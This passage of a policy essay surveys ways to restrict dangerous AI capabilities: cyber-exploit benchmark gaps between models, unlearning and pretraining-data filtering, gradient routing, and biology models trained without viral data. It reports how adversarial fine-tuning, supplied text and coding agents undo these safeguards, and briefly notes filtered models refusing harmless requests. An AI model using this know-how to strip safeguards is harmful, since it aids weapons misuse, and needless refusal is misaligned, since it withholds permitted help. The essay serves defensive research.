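| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Cyber skill rose steeply between two models that had no deliberate cyber training. Opus 4.8 built 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5 built 99. Even if omitting the training kept the skill at a safe level in Opus 4.8, it no longer did in Opus 5. This is the most worrying result in the table for a policy that relies on omitting such training.

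Yet a gap remained, mostly in exploit development. Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at making some progress on OSS-Fuzz, but it completed only 4 exploits, while Mythos 5 completed 13. These numbers are small, and if each of the 17 exploits had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

The Firefox test has more data. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225. But Opus 5 turned only 60% of those attempts into complete exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, likewise found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

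The pattern fits the distinction between general and specialised skill fairly well. Programmers look for mistakes in code every day, so a model learns to find flaws from ordinary work, but few programmers ever build an exploit for a modern browser. A gap between these two skills is also convenient, because defenders need to find flaws at least as much as attackers do. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presents the difference as deliberate.

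The size of the gap depends on how long the models have to work. Another test, ExploitGym, has 869 real flaws and time limits of two and six hours. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 does well with two hours but falls behind Mythos 5 with six. A short test could make a restricted model look closer to an unrestricted one than it is. It could also make the restricted model look safer than it is, since Opus 5 did better on ExploitBench when the testers told it to keep going after it had stopped early.

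### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute found a much smaller gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The institute says Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, in findings that Anthropic reprints in full.

On a simulated company network, Opus 5 reached the final goal in 8 of 10 attempts. On a second network with some basic defences, which no model had completed, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23. This was one step further than the best attempt of either Mythos model, although Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average. A third test simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 has completed it.

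A model can probably do well on these ranges without being especially good at exploit development. The institute builds them around weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Using these weaknesses is easier than building an exploit for a current browser. The institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it has access. If so, Anthropic's omission held back attacks on well-protected software more than attacks on badly protected organisations, which were already easier targets.

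The ranges are easier than real networks in one important way, because nobody responds when the model sets off an alarm. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and defences that respond, and Mythos 5 kept a clear lead there. Both results may therefore be right, since Opus 5 could be about as good as Mythos 5 against a passive network but worse when it has to adapt to changes.

### What else differed between the models

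The comparison would isolate the effect of cyber training only if Mythos 5 had received such training and the two models were otherwise alike. They are not alike, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the highest general capability score of any model it had assessed at the time. Mythos 5 might therefore be better at everything, including exploits.

Other results make that explanation less likely. The Opus 5 system card includes six AI research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three and worse on three. Anthropic also considers the two models comparable on many ordinary benchmarks. But Opus 5 is behind in every row of the table of cyber tests. This suggests that Opus 5 was particularly weak at exploit development, but it doesn't show that missing cyber training was the cause. Some other difference in how Anthropic built the models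 could have had the same effect.

Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public text from the internet, which includes fixes for security flaws, security advice and discussions of past attacks. Software companies fix security problems as part of normal work, so a model trained on their code also learns about security. Some of Opus 5's training data came from other models. If a model better at hacking, such as a Mythos model, wrote part of that data, Opus 5 could have picked up some of its skill without any task that looked like cyber training.

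Anthropic's policy was to avoid adding practice at hacking, which is a weaker measure than removing knowledge. We can't infer from it how well a model would hack if its developer had removed security texts before training, as in filtering experiments. But removing those texts would probably harm a model's other abilities more than removing virology texts would, because a programmer who knows nothing about security writes unsafe code, and a model likely would too.

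Adversarial fine-tuning could also easily reverse the omission in an open-weight model, because the model would already be good at programming and finding flaws.

### How long the gap lasted

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, so the gap had grown again. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reports.

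Mythos 5 was already in use by June, so it took an Opus model somewhat more than three months to match it. What we can conclude about separability depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 5.5. If the company again left out cyber tasks, general progress quickly closed the gap, and d for this restriction was about a quarter of a year. If it included them, it gave up the restriction, and the gap might have lasted longer had it kept the restriction in place. In either case, three months is little time for the slower parts of cyber defence, such as replacing old software in hospitals.

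Rival developers shorten the delay further. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests and was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. The institute thinks cyber skill increasingly arises as a by-product of better programming, reasoning and ability to work alone, and it doesn't attribute GPT-5.5's result to a special effort at hacking. Every developer is competing to sell these general improvements, so one that wants to hold back hacking skill has to keep counteracting a side effect of improving its main product.

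Hacking skill is reaching cheaper models too. In results Anthropic published in July, Sonnet 5 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Sonnet 5.5, released in September, beat Anthropic's flagship on a programming test. It was also the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards that the company had previously reserved for its best models, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026).

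## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers have more control over a capability that depends on rare facts than over hacking, which Anthropic's models got better at even without cyber training. They can filter those facts out of the training data, or train on everything and then try to make the model unlearn them. Unlearning has been studied heavily because altering a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one, but filtering has held up better so far.

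### Why unlearning is fragile

One standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the finished model a little further on two kinds of text. For text about the forbidden subject, the training pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction) towards a random pattern. For other text, the training keeps the activations as they were. The model then does badly on questions about the forbidden subject and about as well as before on other questions.

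*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on making trained models unlearn knowledge, concludes that existing methods tend to hide the knowledge without really erasing it. In one of the experiments it covers, attackers without access to the model's weights used specially built prompts to recover 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to make a small model trained on Wikipedia forget biology. After 50 more training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of text, the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

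Further training can undo a model's protection even when it doesn't cover the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its activations. The protection quickly failed when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that trains such a model on its own documents could unintentionally restore the dangerous knowledge.

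*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Earlier unlearning methods change the dominant directions, and retraining easily reverses those changes. A new method that works on the minor directions resisted retraining better, so unlearning may still improve, though it always starts from a model that has already learned the subject.

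### Filtering step by step

Filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the subject in the first place. Unlike AI companies, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have publicly described the whole process.

The first step is to label the data. The researchers' collection held more than 400 million documents, too many for people to read. They used a language model to list about 6,000 terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, and a simple program searched every document for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. All this took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

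Then the developer has to decide how much to remove. The team's strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a more specialised set used at the end. Their weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed only 5%. Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the team's biology filter caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was on the subject.

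The team next trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The ordinary and filtered models differed only in their data, so any difference in their knowledge came from the filter.

Testing has to cover both what the model lost and what it kept. To measure what was lost, the team used WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Random guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. To see what the models had kept, the team tested general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and school and college biology.

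### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The filtered models scored close to chance on the dangerous subject. Removing nearly a tenth of the training documents otherwise did surprisingly little harm. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the general knowledge test.

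Filtering also withstood far more adversarial fine-tuning than unlearning does. The team trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps, and they still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed more than ten times sooner.

That is strong evidence that filtering works better than unlearning, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard costs under $100 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The cost of computing would stop almost nobody, even if a full recovery took several times as much training.

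Finding the text may be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Someone who wanted to teach a model to make weapons would need genuinely dangerous material and enough expertise to recognise it, though how much material is unknown. EleutherAI therefore claims that filtering provides "resistance", not "robustness", and hopes that resistance is enough against people who can't get good data.

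Filtering did little to limit models when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored little better than chance. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

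O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the topic, which helped them guess.

### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents from training data is imprecise. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention food poisoning once, and a document-level filter must either keep the dangerous sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead.

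They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about weapons for anyone to measure, so medicine stood in for the dangerous subject and biology for the neighbouring subject worth keeping. A classifier judged each token by the words on both sides of it, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford then compared two ways of dealing with the medical tokens:

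- *Loss masking* leaves the medical words in place, so the model can use them to understand the sentence, but doesn't train it to predict them.
- *Token removal* also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. The surrounding text becomes harder to follow.

Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but harmed biology knowledge less. The largest models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than usual in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an ordinary model's, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

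Rathi and Radford found that token removal did not stop models from learning which questions to refuse, a risk when a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject. After being trained to refuse health questions, these models refused them about twice as often as ordinary models did, without refusing more questions on other subjects. Models trained on filtered documents were worse at telling health questions from others and often refused harmless requests too.

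### From slowdown to time

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown in effective compute:

slowdown = C / C*

Here C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C* is the compute needed to train an ordinary model that predicts medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

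If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a slowdown S corresponds to a lag of

log S / log g years.

If training compute grew tenfold a year, for example, removing tokens would put a model 3.8 years behind in medicine, and filtering documents would put it 1.5 years behind. If a general slowdown cut that growth to fourfold a year, the lags would be 6.4 and 2.5 years.

A lag of nearly four years would be a large d in the exposure formula, long enough for institutions to do a good deal of work. The lag might be even longer, because the slowdown increased with model size in these experiments, so a filtered model would need more than 7,000 times the compute to match today's unfiltered one.

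But there are several reasons to distrust the conversion. The models were tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow until they can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slipped through. The figure of 7,000 also probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size.

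Results from filtering medical text out of training data may not carry over to weapons. Medical text is easy to find because it has its own vocabulary, and the subject is so large that a few missed pages hardly matter. For a narrow technique, a few missed pages might contain most of what a model needs. Predicting medical text is also different from treating a patient, let alone from getting an experiment to work in a laboratory.

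The conversion also assumes that every developer filters out dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports removing duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves filtering for individual harms to future versions.

### How much text restores the knowledge

Even if every developer filtered, the slowdown would apply only to training from scratch. An attacker who has a filtered model's weights needs only enough text to teach it the missing knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Token removal was still the most effective method, but it required only about 9 times as much text as document filtering, whereas the slowdown figures suggest a more than 200-fold advantage.

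Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found an even smaller advantage. They also used medicine as the stand-in and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 2.2 times as much medical text after token filtering as after document filtering.

The paper's own method adds active suppression to document filtering. The developer keeps some of the removed documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting them. In the largest model, this raised the text needed to 20 times the amount for document filtering alone, with almost no effect on general text. The multiple was only 3 in the smallest model, so the method seems to improve with scale. The model lost some knowledge of biology, though less than with token filtering.

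The table shows how much text on the removed subject it took to bring a model back to the level of an ordinary one.

| Work | Model and subject | After unlearning | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters, medicine | 0.15 million tokens (unlearning added to document filtering) | 0.10 million (documents), 0.23 million (tokens), 2.09 million (documents with suppression) |
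| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biothreat proxy | under about 30 million tokens | more than 300 million tokens |

The amount of text needed to recover the filtered knowledge ranges from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to more than 300 million, so no single figure describes filtering in general. Part of the range comes from what the researchers counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues required right answers to exam questions, while the others measured how well the model predicted text, which can improve partly because the model picks up the style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tuned the attack separately for each model to need as little text as possible. This is the better test, since a real attacker would do the same, and it produced by far the smallest amounts.

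These numbers matter most for open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Its tests on protein models, a separate kind of AI, found the filter effective but not necessarily durable.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter depends on accurate labels, and it leaves every user, including vaccine researchers, with a model that lacks knowledge of the filtered subject. *Gradient routing* is meant to solve both problems. The developer trains on all the data but directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a small set of parameters reserved for it, and can delete those parameters afterwards.

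In the version by Shilov and colleagues, labels determine which parameters each piece of text may change. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved parameters. While the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

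The method is useful mainly because what a model learns from unlabelled dangerous text also tends to be stored in the reserved parameters. Once these parameters have begun to specialise, they do most of the processing of similar text and therefore absorb most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deleting the reserved parameters, they found that the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. Less knowledge leaked into the remaining parameters in larger models, although even the largest model tested was very small.

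The researchers also used gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Reversing the removal took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as with strict filtering. Gradient routing made training 5 to 6% less efficient.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run provides 16 models. A hospital laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public uses one without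 it. Training a separate filtered model for each of only five combinations would have taken five times as much compute.

GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering at every model size from 50 million parameters up, and both methods worked better in larger models. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, because Roland and colleagues trained each of them only once. They also allowed the attacker just half a million tokens.

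GRAM did clearly better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is one divided by the slowdown, where 1 means the model lost nothing and lower numbers mean it lost more. With half the data unlabelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM.

Those ratios correspond to slowdowns of only 1.2 and 1.7, far below 7,000. Missing labels explain some of the difference, and different ways of measuring probably explain much of the rest. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated words from their medical test texts, so their figure covers almost only medical words. Roland and colleagues averaged over whole texts, in which most words are ordinary, and found that the damage was concentrated in a few technical terms. Both measures are legitimate, but a slowdown figure means little unless it comes with a description of the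 words it covers.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM work, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives the model one fixed set of capabilities. But Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Whether filters can be precise enough

When a whole subject is filtered out of their training data, small models lose it and keep related subjects fairly well. A frontier developer would want to remove something much narrower, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, while keeping the biology that helps people develop drugs. A narrow filter may leave in so much related material that it hardly affects what a capable model can do, while a broad one may make the model useless to biologists.

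Results from AI companies are less encouraging than the academic ones. In 2025 Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. The filter preserved the model's useful abilities but cut its margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by only 33%, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* fell nearly to chance. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's result as agreeing with his team's, but said that both were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He wants more open research, since companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell whether the method failed or the company used it badly.

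Better labels should help, but it's unclear how much. Rathi and Radford found that even a few labelling errors make filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, and a large enough model will still learn most of the harmless material from what is left. Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale. They cite research on deliberately planted text, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a larger model trained on more text needs a more accurate filter to prevent it from learning more of that knowledge than a smaller model would.

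Developers also need a way to label the data. Rathi and Radford used Claude models to help label training text for far weaker models. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do this, although recognising that a passage is about virology is much easier than understanding everything it might teach.

One alternative is to filter training data by its measured effect on the model instead of by topic. *Bergson* (2026) presents software that traces a model's abilities back to its training data. The software's developers gave one of the *Deep Ignorance* models some biothreat-related training and estimated how much each token had contributed. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens, which worsened the model's performance on the subject 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. Random removal is a weak baseline, and a comparison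 with an ordinary topic filter would be more informative. But the method could in principle find influential passages that never mention a dangerous subject, which a topic filter would miss.

No labelling method will help if the dangerous skill is the same as the useful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no precise knowledge, and models can pick it up from almost anywhere. Hacking skill that grows without any cyber training looks more like such a tendency than like a precise fact. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't contradict this, because the researchers trained it on academic papers and tested how well the model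 predicted such papers, not whether the model could break into computer systems.

### Working it out or looking it up

The most fundamental objection, raised by a commenter replying to O'Brien, is that a model this easy to keep ignorant can't be very clever. A clever model that knew plenty of chemistry and biology ought to be able to work out the rest. People discovered this knowledge once, so a model that reasons better than they did could presumably discover it again.

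The experiments can't settle whether a frontier model could reconstruct knowledge left out of its training. None of the filtered models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and none was good at long chains of reasoning. Frontier models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the filtered models' failure to reconstruct medicine from biology is almost no evidence that a frontier model would fail too.

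Still, pure reasoning works best in mathematics. Much of what matters in biology comes from experiments whose results were hard to predict, such as which of many mutations lets a virus spread through the air. A model trained without these results can narrow the possibilities, but someone may still have to test the remaining ones in a laboratory. Filtering is therefore likely to keep such facts from a model for longer than it keeps general methods, which a model that reasons well could work out from textbooks.

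A filtered model can look up the missing facts more easily than it can derive them. Models now routinely search the web, and the open-book test showed that a filtered model can use what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, the user could have found it without the model. That is a good answer for a fact on a web page, but a weaker one for scattered technical papers, which a novice would need help to find and understand.

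*Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether removable modules would still be useful once models keep learning and can re-derive what is missing. A model that retained everything it looked up would gradually regain the knowledge filtered out of its training, so its developer would have to filter what it read during use as well.

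A company that runs its own filtered model can keep dangerous papers in a separate database and open it only to vetted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, so that the same model serves both the public and specialists. Rathi and Radford add that a model which has to reason its way to a dangerous answer will usually write out many intermediate steps, giving an automatic monitor more chances to detect it. An unfiltered model might produce the same answer from memory in one line. Neither measure works for open-weight models.

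## Biological design models

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of language models, which learn biology from text. Other AI models learn from the sequences of biological molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids and a genome is a long sequence of four chemical letters, so a developer can train a model to predict parts of either sequence much as a language model predicts words. Such a model can estimate which mutations would damage a protein, and some can propose proteins or stretches of DNA that don't exist in nature.

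In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how biosecurity researchers first divided the risks into two kinds. General language models "raise the floor" by making dangerous knowledge easier for novices to use, while specialised models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design worse pathogens. This division is getting harder to draw because general models can now operate specialised ones, write the code to modify them and help build new ones.

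Specialised models look like the easiest case for a targeted restriction. The dangerous subject is clear, and databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can leave certain viruses out of the training data without relying on a classifier to identify them. A general slowdown would be hard to apply to these models because they need so little computing power.

### Too small for a frontier cap

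EvolutionaryScale says it used 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of its protein model ESM3. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models, most of them specialised, and finds that the largest biology-specific training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than frontier ones. A cap on training compute that stopped the next frontier language model would therefore still allow developers to scale up all of these biology-specific runs.

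In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the US government on any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to report on the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but could still build and publish the models. President Trump revoked the order, including the biology threshold, on 20 January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

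The table compares the two thresholds with some models. The figures for Evo 2 and the model by Maiwald and colleagues are rough estimates from the six-FLOP rule.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Largest protein model trained by Maiwald and colleagues | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Evo 2, smaller version (7 billion parameters) | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| *Biology threshold of the 2023 order* | 10²³ |
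| ESM3, largest version | 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| *General threshold of the 2023 order* | 10²⁶ |

The lower threshold would have covered the largest biology models, but size is a poor guide to danger in this field. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits biological models more than a shortage of computing power does, perhaps especially in the abilities that matter for misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that tools built for one purpose still outperform large biology models on specific tasks. The most worrying model might therefore be a small one. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless models, since protein engineering and the design of small molecules, which most drugs are made of, account for nearly half of Epoch AI's catalogue.

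### Training without viruses

The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) out of its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses. When they prompted it to generate such proteins, the results were essentially random.

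The model did well on most other subjects. It predicted the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins about as well as the best protein models, and a classifier built on it set a record at judging variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Scientists have also used it to design working viruses that attack bacteria. *Evo 2*, a retrospective by Arc Institute, which led the project, presents these viruses as a possible treatment for antibiotic-resistant infections. Evo 2 thus kept many of its medical uses, though it is of little help for studying human viruses.

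EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the version of ESM3 whose weights it published. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. The exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins.

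Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and biology models in general predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, so it is hard to say how much of Evo 2's weakness comes from the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins.

Their results bear on whether a capability can stay restricted while general ability grows. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for non-viral proteins rose by 0.23, with or without the filter. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.20 in the unfiltered models but only 0.07 in the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins and 36% as much on viral proteins,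 although the uncertainty on the second figure runs from 13% to 60%.

This is good but uneven evidence of separability, at least among skills with proteins. Most of the loss in skill was on one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best, and there was almost no loss on some other families. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

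A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. In the 650-million-parameter model, leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect people, about 0.1% of the data, raised the loss on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives. The text filters in *Deep Ignorance* discarded a far larger share of their data.

### Reversing the exclusion

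Anyone can download Evo 2, and its developers warned that further training might undo their precaution. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that further training could partly undo it. The retrained model was better at predicting unfamiliar human viruses, but it scored only 0.6 on one test relevant to misuse, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

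*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on some viruses quickly restored the excluded knowledge about their close relatives, but restored it much less easily for more distant ones. It also found that Evo 2's internal activations already contained some information about viral mutations. Viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, so a model that captures how cells work probably also contains some information about viruses.

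The protein models recovered more completely. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in their largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but at present it would deter hardly anyone. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so an attacker could find it easily.

That leaves technical skill as a barrier, and general-purpose AI is lowering it. In March 2026, an AI engineer who had co-written the Righetti study but had no background in biology spent a weekend repeating the work of Black and colleagues with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The biological model improved on the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on unfamiliar ones wasn't statistically significant, and the engineer had training code that the original team had lacked. Still, the agent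 did most of the difficult work. AI's progress in programming, which nobody was trying to restrict, had weakened a restriction on biology in a different model. Slowing AI as a whole would at least postpone this effect.

Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk from a retrained Evo 2 low, because other public models are already better at some of the tasks relevant to misuse. This is reassuring about Evo 2 but not about targeted restriction, since less careful developers had already released what Evo 2's developers withheld. Excluding frontier language models, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the models in its catalogue. Universities build most biology models, so an agreement among a few companies would not cover most of them.

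Developers also build on each other's work. About a fifth of the catalogued models are retrained versions of existing ones, most often of ESM-2, an older family of protein models whose training data included viruses. Developers keep releasing new open models. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes a set from the non-profit Biohub, which had recruited the ESM3 team. One of them has designed proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immune disease. Such uses help explain why few biologists want to keep these tools closed.

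### Restricting the data

Computing power is a small part of the cost of many biological models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If the next dangerous ability also needs data on that scale, controlling the data could delay it far longer than limiting computing power would.

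*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created data. Level 0 would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The higher levels range from data from which a model could learn what viruses look like in general to data on variants more dangerous than natural ones. As the levels rise, users would have their access logged, then have to prove who they are, and then need approval for a particular project. At the top two levels, they would run their code in a secure environment that holds the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in that environment.

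The experiments give this plan some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the models lost capability mainly on those groups, so they weren't simply generalizing from one family to another. But Evo 2 recovered quickly on closely related viruses, which suggests that controls would have to cover whole groups, because withholding a single species would achieve little.

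The plan does not restrict data that is already public, which is a large gap. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, in addition to their sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this worked generally. Rules in one country would also do little if laboratories elsewhere published similar data.

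Researchers who need such data may face delays. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, already uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the reviews can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions and attempts to block disfavoured research, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Their plan therefore includes an independent board, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. They also want Congress to pay for a secure environment that small laboratories could use, because one with enough computing power to train AI would be expensive.

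They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. That would help once people were falling ill, but too late for a vaccine developer who wanted to prepare beforehand. In the exposure formula, the months spent waiting for access count towards s, the delay to the defence.

Another difficulty is that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on closed data can do, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the American government that it didn't expect scientists to agree on whether the best way to reduce the risks is to monitor computing power, limit data or limit access to models.

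### Screening DNA orders

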